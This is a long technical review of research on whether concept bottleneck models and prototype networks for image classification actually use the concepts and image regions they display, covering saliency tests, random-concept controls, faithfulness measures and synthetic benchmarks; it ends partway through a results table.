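Saliency maps are heat maps of the pixels that influenced an output, and the simplest kind shows the gradient at each pixel. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) made these maps for individual concepts instead of the final label. They used two bottleneck models trained on CUB, one jointly and one independently, and chose pictures where both predicted the concept correctly. For "wing pattern", the maps covered the whole bird. For "leg colour", none of the three methods they tried highlighted the leg.

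Furby and colleagues measured the distance between the most relevant point on each concept's map and the annotated position of the part. With layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels, the distance averaged about 100 pixels in images 299 pixels wide. The maps often highlighted the bird's eyes, whichever concept they were for. With Integrated Gradients, another common method, the distances for most parts were about a third longer.

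The model and the pictures were the same, so that difference comes from the methods. A map that covers the whole bird may mean that the network uses the whole bird, or only that the method spreads its estimates widely. Gradients can also understate a part's importance. If a "white tail" score is already close to 1, a tiny change to the tail may hardly affect it, even if the score would fall sharply without the tail. Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspect that existing saliency methods are poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

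*CBM-Bench* (2026) reports a similar problem with more recent models. It measures the share of a saliency map's total weight that falls inside the outline of the correct part. This share was around 16% on PartImageNet and 5% on PASCAL-Part, although the models predicted the concepts accurately. The choice of saliency method changed the results and sometimes changed which model scored highest. The scores also depend on part size, since a map spread evenly over the image would score 5% for any part that fills 5% of it.

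### Changing the pixels

Changing part of a picture and recomputing the concept scores is a more direct test. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that is enough to determine its value. Write L_j(x) for the local region of concept j in picture x, and g(x)_j for the concept's predicted score. They propose these measures, given here for a single picture:

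```
locality leakage:       mean over j of  max | g(x′)_j − g(x)_j |
                        x′ is any picture identical to x inside L_j(x)

locality intervention:  mean over j of  max | g(x*)_j − g(x)_j |
                        x* is a picture in the dataset with the same
                        true value of concept j

relevant masking:       mean over j of  | g(M(x, j))_j − g(x)_j |
irrelevant masking:     mean over j and k of  | g(M(x, k))_j − g(x)_j |
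                        M(x, k) is x with the region of concept k covered;
                        the regions of j and k do not overlap
```

Locality leakage measures the most that the "white tail" score can change when everything in the image except the tail is altered. It is different from the leakage of label information into concept scores. Locality intervention uses only real pictures and measures how much the score varies among birds that all have white tails. Masking covers one region at a time. If the network bases the score on the tail, covering the tail should change it a lot and covering the head should barely change it.

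Locality intervention can miss cases where a network predicts an attribute without relying on the image region it names. On CUB with species-level attribute labels, a network that always recognised the species and looked up its attributes would give every white-tailed bird the same correct score for a white tail. Its locality intervention would be zero, the best possible value.

### Triangles and squares

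Raman and colleagues first used artificial pictures with one, two, four or eight positions, each containing a triangle or a square. The concepts describe the shape at each position. The shapes are independent, so a triangle on the left gives no information about the shape on the right, and using the wrong region doesn't help a network predict a concept.

Convolutional networks with three to seven layers all learned these concepts perfectly, but their locality leakage was at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and above 0.9 with seven layers. Leakage rose with depth even when the researchers held constant either the number of weights or the size of the area that each final feature depends on. Fully connected networks, which have no sliding filters, did not show this pattern. Stopping training early, penalising large weights and training on altered pictures could not bring leakage below about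 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

A high worst-case score doesn't mean that a network normally relies on the wrong region. The paper's results table lists masking scores for the shapes, but according to the caption the researchers left that test out, so these figures need caution. For the seven-layer bottleneck, covering the relevant shape changed its score by 0.500, and covering another shape changed it by 0.052. That is close to ideal, yet the same model has a locality leakage of 1.000. It apparently uses the right shape in ordinary pictures, but a deliberately chosen change elsewhere can overturn its prediction.

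### Covering the tail

For real photographs, the researchers used CUB and a version of COCO with ten kinds of object as concepts. CUB gives only a central point for each part, so they blacked out pixels up to 30% of the picture's width from that point, except those closer to another part. In COCO they blacked out the box around an object. They compared an ordinary bottleneck with a label-free bottleneck, a concept embedding model and a probabilistic bottleneck, which represents each concept by a range of possible vectors to express uncertainty.

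| Data and model | Change when the concept's own region is covered | Change when another region is covered |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, ordinary bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB, label-free | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB, concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB, probabilistic | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO, ordinary bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO, concept embedding | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO, probabilistic | 0.024 | 0.008 |

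On CUB, it made almost no difference which part the researchers covered. The small changes in the middle column are weaker evidence against the networks than they seem, because most CUB attributes are absent from most birds. A hypothetical network might look only at the tail, correctly score "white tail" as 1 or 0, and fall back on 0.1 when the tail is hidden. If 10% of birds have white tails, covering the tail would change its score by 0.9 for those birds and by 0.1 for the rest, or 0.18 on average. The ordinary bottleneck's 0.113 isn't far below that. But covering any other part would not change the hypothetical network's score, whereas it changed the ordinary bottleneck's by 0.107.

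Black patches are also unlike anything in the training photographs, so they might disturb every score. Raman and colleagues repeated the test with patches of the average colour and got similar results, but any patch is still unusual compared with the training photographs.

A separate test on tails gives stronger evidence. The researchers took predictions of tail colour and tail shape that the network had made with at least 75% confidence and covered the tail with circles of increasing size. The largest circles had a radius of 30% of the picture's width and covered neighbouring parts as well. If the network had relied on the tail, its confidence should have dropped to around 50%. Larger circles did change the scores more, but most of the confidence remained even with the largest. Disturbance from the patch can't easily explain why the predictions held up when the tail was covered, so the network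 must have been using the rest of the picture.

Raman and colleagues conclude that it infers the tail from the head and body. They support this with a theorem about predicting one concept from others. Suppose there are s known attribute values, such as "black crown", each of which occurs in at least a share β of pictures. Suppose also that whenever one of them occurs, it predicts the tail colour with an error of at most α. Then some predictor that ignores the tail has an error of at most

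```
α + (1 − β)^s
```

With ten such cues, an α of 0.05 and a β of 0.3, this is 0.05 + 0.7^10, or about 0.08. The second term is the chance that none of the cues is present. The proof multiplies probabilities as if the cues were independent, but a bird's attributes tend to occur together. If all ten cues always appeared in the same pictures, they would be no better than one, and up to 70% of pictures would have none of them. The formula therefore gives too low a value for birds, but a network can still predict tails accurately without using them if other attributes are informative enough.

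The researchers recommend training on many different combinations of concepts, so that no attribute is a reliable substitute for another. Locality intervention fell when they included more combinations. With half of the available combinations, it was 0.06 for the pictures with eight shapes and 0.14 for both CUB and COCO. They also recommend smaller networks, and concept embedding or probabilistic models. The table gives only weak support for those models. On CUB, their scores change less wherever the patch is placed, including over the part itself, so these models are not more local. The probabilistic model does distinguish the regions on COCO, but its score changes by only 0.024 when the object itself is hidden.

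### When the surroundings are fair evidence

People also use context. A birdwatcher who sees only the front of a crow will say that its tail is black, and will almost certainly be right. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that a model can predict a hidden tail's colour only from something else, such as the chest. But they deny that this is a strength of concept bottlenecks because, in their view, a concept score should reflect the presence of the concept, not something correlated with it.

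A classifier can sensibly infer "black tail" from the rest of a crow if the score means that the bird has a black tail. If the score means that a black tail is visible in the picture, the same inference is a mistake. CUB's species-level labels use the first meaning, but a user who reads "black tail" as a reason for the label "crow" is likely to assume the second.

Whether the network saw a part or inferred it from another part affects how strongly that part supports the label. Suppose two species are equally common, and a black cap makes one four times as likely as the other, giving odds of 4 to 1 (80%). An independent sighting of an equally informative white tail would raise the odds to 16 to 1 (94%). If the network inferred the white tail from the black cap, the odds are still 4 to 1, even though the display lists both parts as reasons.

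A classifier needs some context even when the part is fully visible. A white patch is recognisable as a tail only from where it joins the bird, and a small dark triangle may be a beak or a thorn. The smallest region that determines "white tail" therefore probably extends beyond the tail, and covering the rest of the bird should have some effect. For a concept such as overall size, the local region is the whole image, so the test doesn't apply. The need for context doesn't explain the CUB results, because a network that used the body only to locate the tail would lose confidence once the tail was hidden.

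### Better labels

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, suspected that the problem came more from CUB's labels than from the bottleneck. They made 10,000 pictures, each showing three playing cards. The concepts were the 52 cards, and the label was the type of poker hand. Every card listed as present was visible.

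For each concept, they calculated the share of the positive relevance on the three cards that fell on the correct card. This share was between 70% and 80% for most cards, whether the hands were random or chosen to balance the types. For an ordinary network without concept training, it was 30% to 40%, about what an even spread over three cards would give.

They then imitated CUB by giving each type of hand a fixed set of three cards. The two and four of hearts now appeared only together, so the network could not learn from the labels which was which. For most concepts, the relevance no longer fell mainly on the right card. The four of clubs, which appeared with different other cards in two types of hand, was an exception. Concept accuracy was 99.99%, slightly higher than in the other versions, so it did not reveal the problem.

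Chest x-rays were harder. The researchers trained bottlenecks on CheXpert, about 224,000 images labelled for findings such as fluid around the lungs, and compared the saliency maps with outlines drawn by radiologists. Even for the best concept, just under 40% of the relevance fell inside the outline. When they kept only images with one fixed list of findings, the maps for different findings highlighted much the same area. But these reduced datasets were far smaller, in one case only 636 images, so the fixed list may not be the only cause of the overlap.

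This work shows that an unmodified bottleneck can learn to use the right region if the labels are accurate and the concepts occur in varied combinations. However, it relies on saliency maps, with all their weaknesses, and cards are much easier to separate than the parts of a bird. In the experiment with triangles and squares, the bottleneck also depended mainly on the right shape, but changes far from that shape could still affect its predictions, even with clean labels.

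### Training the network to use the right place

Another approach is to change the training so that the network has a reason to use the right region. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, do this without human concept labels:

1. A language model proposes concepts that combine an attribute with a part, such as "black beak".
2. The program cuts each training picture into patches, and CLIP scores how well each patch matches each phrase.
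3. The program learns one prototype vector per concept, using the CLIP scores to decide which concepts are plausible for a patch.
4. An extra loss penalises the network when the regions that influence a concept's score differ from the regions that resemble its prototype.

On CUB, the most active area for a concept included the annotated point of the correct part 72% of the time, compared with 65% for an earlier label-free bottleneck and 54% for VLG-CBM, which uses boxes from an object detector. These areas came from Grad-CAM, a saliency method that combines a layer's features with their average gradients. The extra loss in step 4 uses almost the same calculation, so the network was trained on something very close to what the test measures.

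The researchers also ran a deletion test, which is more independent. They blacked out the box around the relevant part and measured how much of the concept's score remained:

| Data | Locality-aware | Earlier label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 79% | 87% | 90% |
| Animals (ImageNet) | 88% | 94% | 99% |
| Skin disease (Fitzpatrick17k) | 66% | 81% | 89% |

The new design was better on all three collections, and its label accuracy on CUB was 75.2%, between those of the other two designs. But concepts kept most of their score when the part was blacked out. The reported ratio and difference imply that the average CUB concept score fell from roughly 0.85 to 0.68. A score of 0.5 is the midpoint between absent and present, so the network would typically still predict a black beak with the beak blacked out.

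If someone has marked the regions, a network can learn from them directly. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) describes a bottleneck trained this way. For regions smaller than 1% of the picture, such as a bird's eye, this bottleneck located the concept correctly 83.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% to 52.1% for three others. Removing the region training without changing the architecture sharply reduced its localisation scores.

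Designers can also build the link between concept and part into the architecture. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) assigns each concept to a part in advance and predicts it from the features gathered there. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses prototype parts to predict concepts from particular positions in the feature map. On five of the six datasets in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, however, this prototype design located concepts less well than every bottleneck trained with concept labels. One difficulty with such designs is that a single position in a feature map can contain information from much of the image.

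### How distant pixels reach a patch

In a convolutional network, a feature's receptive field is the set of pixels that can affect it. With 3 × 3 filters, a feature in the first layer depends on a 3 × 3 block of pixels, one in the second layer on 5 × 5, and one in the third on 7 × 7. Layers that shrink the grid make the field grow faster. By the end of a deep network, a single one of ProtoPNet's 49 grid positions can depend on most of the picture. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) reports that the smallest average receptive field among the networks it considers covers about 70% of the picture, and proposes a design that keeps these fields small.

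ProtoPNet shows the user a small box, as if the similarity score came only from the pixels inside it. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested whether it does on CUB. For each photograph, they took the prototype with the highest score, left its box untouched, and altered the pixels outside the box to try to lower the score. If the score depended only on the pixels inside the box, these changes could not affect it.

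They tested ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two related models: ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between species, and TesNet, which compares vectors by projecting one onto another instead of measuring the distance between them.

| Design | Average fall in similarity score | Label accuracy before | Label accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
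| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPNet with the remedy | 1.7% | 76.5% | 74.0% |

The designs calculate similarity differently, so the percentages in the second column are only roughly comparable. ProtoTree's scores fell by just 6.5%, but it lost the most accuracy, perhaps because of its branching design. As with locality leakage, these effects come from deliberately chosen changes, and ordinary background variation would probably matter less.

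Sacha and colleagues' remedy changes training in two ways. The network processes each picture a second time with everything outside the box hidden, and a loss penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. The program also covers random rectangles in the training pictures. Random covering alone reduced the fall in ProtoPNet's scores to 5.0% and raised its accuracy on unaltered photographs to 78.6%. Most of the benefit therefore came from this simpler step, and the second pass made training about 40% slower.

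The box can also start out in the wrong place. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) found in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* that the display methods of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree don't correctly identify the regions the networks use. This error can make a network look worse than it is. For example, a box on a branch suggests the network relies on the background, when a more faithful method might place the box on the bird.

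### Patches that look alike only to the network

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if the network scores patches as similar exactly when people see them as similar. They found failures in both directions. They used changes too small for people to notice to make the network match a prototype of a bird's head to another bird's stomach, with a very high similarity score. The predicted label stayed correct, so measuring label accuracy would not have revealed the faulty explanation.

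In the other experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on bird photographs after applying heavy JPEG compression to those of half the species. The compression leaves traces that people barely see. When they tested the network on uncompressed photographs of those species, the similarity scores dropped sharply, although the birds looked the same. The network had evidently learned to use the traces. Its display still matched a patch of one bird to a patch of another, so a user would have assumed that the match was based on feathers. Something like this could happen by accident if, for example, one hospital supplied most of the pictures of a disease. Hoffmann and colleagues report that training on altered pictures makes the explanations more stable but reduces accuracy.

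Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, replaced a bird classifier's prototypes with patches from photographs of cars. The classifier was ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a transformer. They chose the car patches whose vectors were closest to the original prototypes, then retrained the last layer. Accuracy on CUB fell from 87.2% to 85.7% with one transformer, from 86.1% to 83.6% with another, and from 84.5% to 77.8% with the smallest. One model's explanation for the label "least auklet" was that the bird's eye resembled a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

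Some of these matches have a recognisable basis, such as a blue bird matched with blue paintwork, so the experiment doesn't prove that the original bird prototypes were misleading. But the classifier works with vectors, and vectors from cars worked nearly as well, so high accuracy is no evidence that the displayed patches explain the label. If the replacements had come from other birds, few users would have noticed anything wrong.

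Baniecki and Biecek also manipulated a prototype network for medical images so that a small mark in the corner usually changed the diagnosis but barely changed the displayed explanation. They argue, but didn't test, that concept bottlenecks would be harder to manipulate unnoticed, because anyone can compare a named concept with the picture. That comparison can only catch wrong scores. If a network infers "white tail" from the head and the tail is white, the comparison won't show that the network used the wrong region.

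## Controls with meaningless concepts and with known answers

One kind of control removes the thing that is supposed to matter and measures what changes, for example by replacing a bird classifier's prototypes with patches of cars. With a concept bottleneck model, a researcher can similarly replace the concepts with nonsense, retrain the model and compare its accuracy. If accuracy barely falls, high accuracy with sensible concepts is no evidence that their meaning matters. Such controls matter more now that other networks, rather than people, often supply both the names of the concepts and their values.

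### Concepts without annotators

Annotating 50 concepts takes 50 judgements for every picture, so few collections have such annotations. Designers who want to avoid this work usually proceed in four steps:

1. A language model lists visible features for each class. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the program uses three kinds of question and asks each one twice. It then discards phrases longer than 30 characters, near-duplicates, and phrases too similar to a class name. On CIFAR-100, this left an average of 17.5 out of 26.4 phrases per class.
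2. Another network gives every training picture a value for every phrase. CLIP supplies matching scores. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from written descriptions, supplies yes-or-no labels and boxes. A multimodal chat model such as LLaVA can simply answer whether the feature is present.
3. A pretrained image network, whose weights usually stay frozen, turns each picture into a list of features h. Training fits a small concept layer P that predicts the machine-supplied values from h.
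4. Training then fits a label predictor W to the output of P, usually with a penalty that pushes many of its weights towards zero.

The filter for class names prevents "flamingo" from becoming a concept for the class "flamingo". Post-hoc bottlenecks add the concept layer to an already trained network. Some post-hoc designs skip the second step and learn P from a separate set of human-annotated images.

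### How a label predictor can undo the concepts

In many of these designs, P and W are both linear, meaning they only multiply their inputs by weights and add the results. Two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one, and W can cancel out whatever P did.

Suppose the image network produces two features, h₁ and h₂, and the concept layer computes two concepts from them:

```
c₁ = 1·h₁ + 2·h₂
c₂ = 3·h₁ + 5·h₂          P = [[1, 2], [3, 5]]
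```

Suppose also that the best classifier without any concepts would use the weights [1, 0], so that its score is just h₁. The label predictor can reproduce this score exactly with the weights [−5, 2]:

```
W · P  =  [−5·1 + 2·3,  −5·2 + 2·5]  =  [1, 0]
```

For a picture with h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 1, the concepts are 6 and 17, and the score is −5 × 6 + 2 × 17 = 4, which is h₁ again. This calculation doesn't use the concepts' names, which could be "yellow belly" and "curved beak" or two random strings of letters. Any other invertible P would work as well with a different W, and a square matrix of random numbers is almost always invertible. Random concepts can therefore match meaningful ones in accuracy.

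The model is still a chain, so if a user changes the first concept from 6 to 5, the score jumps from 4 to 9. A test that only checks whether editing a concept changes the label would count this in the model's favour, even though the concepts are meaningless.

With fewer concepts than features, W can't always undo P. If c₁ is the only concept, pictures with features (4, 1) and (2, 2) both get a concept score of 6, so no weight can recover h₁. But a few concepts are enough if the features vary together. If h₂ is always half of h₁, then c₁ equals 2h₁, and a weight of 0.5 recovers h₁.

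Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, extend this argument to real networks, whose features seem to vary in far fewer independent ways than there are features. They prove that if the features lie in a flat space of m dimensions, m random concepts are almost certain to preserve everything the original classifier used. For curved spaces, they rely on an earlier theorem about random projections. The number of concepts it requires grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of the number of features. In the curved case, the label predictor may have to be nonlinear to recover the features.

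A sparse label predictor, which uses few concepts per class, is less able to undo the mixing exactly. In the example, a predictor limited to one concept could compute a multiple of c₁ or of c₂, but not h₁ alone. However, among thousands of random concepts, a few may happen to separate the classes fairly well.

The effect of a nonlinear step depends on whether it loses information. ReLU, the most common one, replaces negative numbers with zero. For pictures with features (−4, 1) and (−8, 1), it would turn both of the concepts above into zero, so no label predictor could tell the two pictures apart. But a layer with enough units can preserve a number x through ReLU, because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The choice of concepts may therefore make a difference once a nonlinear step is added, but it doesn't have to.

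### Roman law as a set of visual concepts

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) call the cancelling of P by W the linearity problem. The concept sets they used to test it included class descriptions from the language model GPT-3, words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law, and 2,500 random strings such as "hboxpfschan". On ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet categories, linear bottlenecks scored above 85% with both the random strings and the Roman law words. This cancelling probably also explains why the label-free bottleneck in Park's shuffling test lost no accuracy when its concept labels no longer matched the pictures.

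The researchers then put a ReLU between two linear layers inside the concept encoder. (Their abstract places it after the concepts, but the method and experiments sections do not.) With random strings, this model's accuracy on ImageNet100 was roughly 25 percentage points lower than with GPT-3's concepts, so the choice of concepts now made a difference. Results with random strings also varied more between runs, so part of the drop may reflect how hard random targets are to learn. The model scored 85.5% with GPT-3's concepts, so it must still have reached about 60% with random strings, where guessing would give 1%. High accuracy in such a model is therefore still weak evidence that its concepts mean anything.

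Tapli and colleagues also propose a check on the concept set before any training. A vision-language model scores each picture against every concept, and the program converts the 100 highest scores into shares that sum to 1 and calculates their entropy. The entropy is low when a few concepts dominate and reaches 4.61 when all 100 are equal. On ImageNet100, the average was 3.66 for GPT-3's concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. Entropies of 3.66 and 4.57 correspond to 39 and 96 equally strong concepts. On CUB, the gap was much smaller, with 4.31 for the human attributes and 4.49 for Roman law. The check can warn a designer about an unsuitable vocabulary, but even with a suitable one, a trained model's predictions may not depend on what the concepts mean.

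Schmalwasser and colleagues drew the weights of P at random and left the concepts unnamed. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random concepts and approached that of the same network without a bottleneck. Post-hoc bottlenecks with meaningful concepts did only slightly better than random ones of the same size.

Some designers now report this control for their own models. *Concept Flow Models* (2026), for example, uses a pool of random phrases. But according to *CBM-Bench*, researchers still judge most bottlenecks only by label accuracy and concept accuracy.

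### Good labels from poor concepts

Random concepts are an extreme case, since machine-supplied values are partly right in practice. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested whether label accuracy reveals how right these values are, using three image collections with human annotations. The task on Shapes3d, which contains computer-drawn objects, is to detect a red pill-shaped one. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to predict the annotated gender, and on CUB it is to name the bird species. Every model used the same human list of concepts, so differences in vocabulary couldn't affect the comparison.

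The quality of the machine labels varied widely. On CUB, Grounding DINO had an average precision (the share of its labels that are right) of 97% and an average recall (the share of true cases it finds) of 90%. CLIP had 53% and 58%. On Shapes3d, the concepts were simple colours and shapes, but no labeller exceeded 32% precision, perhaps because the drawings look unlike the photographs these networks were trained on.

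Debole and colleagues then trained bottlenecks on human labels, on CLIP's scores (the label-free design) and on Grounding DINO's labels (VLG-CBM). The label score is F1, which combines precision and recall. The concept score measures how well the model ranks pictures with a concept above pictures without it. Both scores have a maximum of 1.

| Task | Concept labels from | Label score | Concept score |
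|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | People | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Shapes3d | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Shapes3d | Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | People | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| CelebA | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| CUB | People | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| CUB | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| CUB | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 |

On CUB, the CLIP model has a better label score than the Grounding DINO model but far worse concepts. On CelebA, both machine-labelled models predict the label better than the human-labelled one but do much worse on the concepts.

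The paper describes its concept scores as areas under the ROC curve, but many are far below 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Either the models ranked pictures backwards or the researchers calculated something else, such as the area under a precision–recall curve, where the score expected from guessing equals the share of pictures that contain the concept. The differences between models are therefore more trustworthy than the scores themselves. The labellers were also small or specialised, and the researchers expect that larger models might do better.

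The label scores on CUB are lower than those published by the models' designers, who used vocabularies of up to ten thousand phrases. Debole and colleagues suspect that a larger vocabulary helps because it preserves more information about the picture, even when the phrases mean nothing. The algebra supports this explanation, since every extra concept gives W another combination of features.

### Two ways for a concept layer to go wrong

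Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept layer faithful if its scores match the true concepts as closely as possible on the pictures the model will classify. This definition is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's, because it covers only whether the concepts are right, not how the label follows from them. Schmalwasser and colleagues give two reasons why a post-hoc bottleneck may fail.

One is a difference between the pictures that taught the concepts and the pictures in the task. A layer that learned "striped" from fabric samples may not recognise stripes on a zebra. To estimate the risk, the researchers train a classifier to tell the two sets of pictures apart from their features. If ε is its error rate, then

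```
divergence  ≈  2 · (1 − 2ε)
```

The result is 0 when the classifier can only guess (ε = 0.5) and 2 when it never makes a mistake. In the experiments, its correlation with the concept layer's actual loss of accuracy on new pictures was above 0.9. The measure is practical because it doesn't require concept labels for the task.

The other reason is a pattern in the labeller's mistakes. Random mistakes tend to average out during training, but consistent ones teach the layer something false. For a linear concept layer, the condition for learning the right concept from wrong labels is

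```
average of (machine label − true label) × feature  =  0      for every feature
```

A feature might be 1 for pictures of water and 0 otherwise, and the labeller might make two mistakes about "boat", both on pictures of water. If it reports one boat that isn't there (+1) and misses one that is (−1), the products of error and feature add up to 0. If it reports two boats that aren't there, the products add up to 2, and the layer learns to treat water as a sign of boats. The researchers therefore measure the size of the labelling errors and how strongly they correlate with the features. Both measurements require true concept labels for at least some pictures.

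They tested these ideas on Elements, a collection of computer-drawn objects with a known shape, colour and texture. The task was to sort single objects into 36 classes. For each concept layer, they compared a trained label predictor with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right:

| Source of the concept labels | Concepts right | Labels right, trained predictor | Labels right, fixed rule |
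|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained predictor was almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy is not evidence about the concepts. The fixed rule is a much better test because it can't adapt to what a score actually measures. Designers can use it for any task where experts can write down how the concepts determine the label.

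Grounding DINO's concept accuracy of 85% is misleadingly high for the same reason as on CUB. Most attributes are absent, so the detector scored well even though it rarely found the ones that were present.

The correlation measure is less convincing as a way to choose a labeller. It averaged 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, and the researchers conclude that Grounding DINO is preferable by this measure. But the differences are tiny, and Grounding DINO's concepts were by far the worst under the fixed rule.

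### Random concepts in explanations of ordinary networks

The same control can expose a faulty measure of faithfulness. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) studied methods that explain an ordinary trained network instead of replacing it with a bottleneck. These methods find directions in the network's features, treat each direction as a concept, and assign each one an importance for a class. A faithfulness measure should give a worse score as the experimenter replaces more of the explanation with random content. Kumar and Ahuja found that the earlier measures they tested failed this check.

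One of those measures, from ICE, uses the concept scores to reconstruct the network's original features and then runs the network's last layer on them. Another, from ConceptSHAP, trains a small network to do the reconstruction. Both measure how much information the concepts preserve, and random concepts can preserve all of it. In the two-feature example, the scores 6 and 17 are enough to recover h₁ and h₂, so the reconstructed features give the right answer of 4 and the concepts get a perfect result. Neither measure uses the importance values that the explanation shows the user, so those values could be arbitrary without changing the result.

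Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, SURF, multiplies each concept score by its reported importance, adds up the products and compares the totals with the network's outputs for all classes. If an explanation gave both random concepts an importance of 1, SURF would compute 6 + 17 = 23 instead of 4 and detect the failure. It would not flag importances of −5 and 2, because they reproduce the output. SURF therefore tests whether a user could calculate the network's output from the explanation, but someone still has to check what the concepts mean. Of the measures compared, only SURF passed the check with random content, and by its standard many visually convincing explanations were unfaithful.

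Kumar and Ahuja left out measures that delete the most important concepts and record how far accuracy falls. They argue that setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly and can produce features unlike any the network has encountered, in which case the network's output means little.

### Pictures with known parts

Blacking out parts of photographs also gives the network unfamiliar input. *FunnyBirds* (2023) avoided this problem by using computer-generated birds. Its 50,500 pictures show 50 invented species, each with a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. An experimenter can generate the same bird without its tail, measure how much the network's output changes, and compare that change with the importance an explanation gives to the tail. Every complete bird has all five parts, so removing one never produces a different species.

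*CBM-Bench* includes a related test that uses generated pictures of birds with one attribute replaced by another. The test scores models separately on detecting the new attribute and on no longer reporting the old one.

The most thorough benchmark of this kind also fixes the rule that connects concepts to labels. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) created 7,680 robots of two types, Glorps and Drents. Each robot has nine body parts with two options each, such as a round or square head, and a known formula determines its type. The feet also come in ten subtypes, five pointed and five flat, but only six appeared in the training pictures, to imitate annotators who have seen a limited sample.

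The researchers trained bottlenecks on five sets of concepts and then supplied the true values for robots whose label a correction seemed likely to change:

| Concepts | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after full correction |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the true formula | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Those an annotator would list from the sample | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
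| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

An ordinary network scored 88%, so the bottleneck model beat it only with the right concepts and human help. In the second row, the annotator's list omits the four foot subtypes that were missing from the sample but appeared on 40% of the test robots. With every listed concept corrected, the model classified 77% of those robots correctly and 92% of the rest.

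A further control shows why true values made the labels worse in the last three rows. The researchers replaced each concept's score with the model's own answer, rounded to yes or no. This added no new information, but accuracy on the affected robots still fell by 11.3 percentage points with CLIP's labels, compared with 14.7 points when they supplied the true values. With the other two machine-made sets, both replacements caused the same drop, 7.8 points for one set and 5.2 for the other. The label predictor had evidently relied on hidden information in the exact scores, which any replacement destroyed. This control needs no annotations, so anyone with a trained bottleneck can run it.

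Because the researchers knew which concept was missing, they could also look for it inside other model designs. In concept embedding models, a probe trained on robots with the unfamiliar feet predicted with 99% accuracy whether those feet were pointed. The label predictor made little use of this information because it had been trained only on the familiar feet. This supports Koh and colleagues' warning about probes.

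Average concept accuracy was a poor guide to how much machine-supplied corrections helped. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model that accepts images, and a simulated expert each got about 80% of the robot concepts right. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the possible gain, but the language model's achieved only 11%, because its answers about whether robots had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting, were guesses.

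In another benchmark, the task is to decide whether a completed Sudoku grid is valid, with one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. With sharp pictures, 97.5% of concept predictions were correct, but 25% of grids had at least one wrong. With blurred pictures, 92.3% were correct and 59% of grids had an error. If the errors were independent, about 50% of sharp grids and 88% of blurred ones would have had at least one, so the errors must have clustered in the harder grids.

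Even so, when the models had to be right on 99% of the grids they chose to answer, the bottleneck answered 80% of the sharp grids and an ordinary network only 3%. Part of this advantage may come from a separate digit reader that supplied the bottleneck's concepts.

### From robots to photographs

Skirzyński and colleagues intend their benchmarks to diagnose causes, and expect a finding to hold elsewhere if the same cause is present. The Sudoku results, for example, should apply to checking forms on which every section must be complete, but not to identifying a bird that remains recognisable with one attribute wrong. Accuracy may be lower on real data than on the benchmarks.

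The researchers did test the harm from correcting machine-supplied concepts on real pictures. They used Derm7pt, a collection of skin lesions with concepts annotated by clinicians, and 25 species from CUB:

| Pictures | Concepts | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
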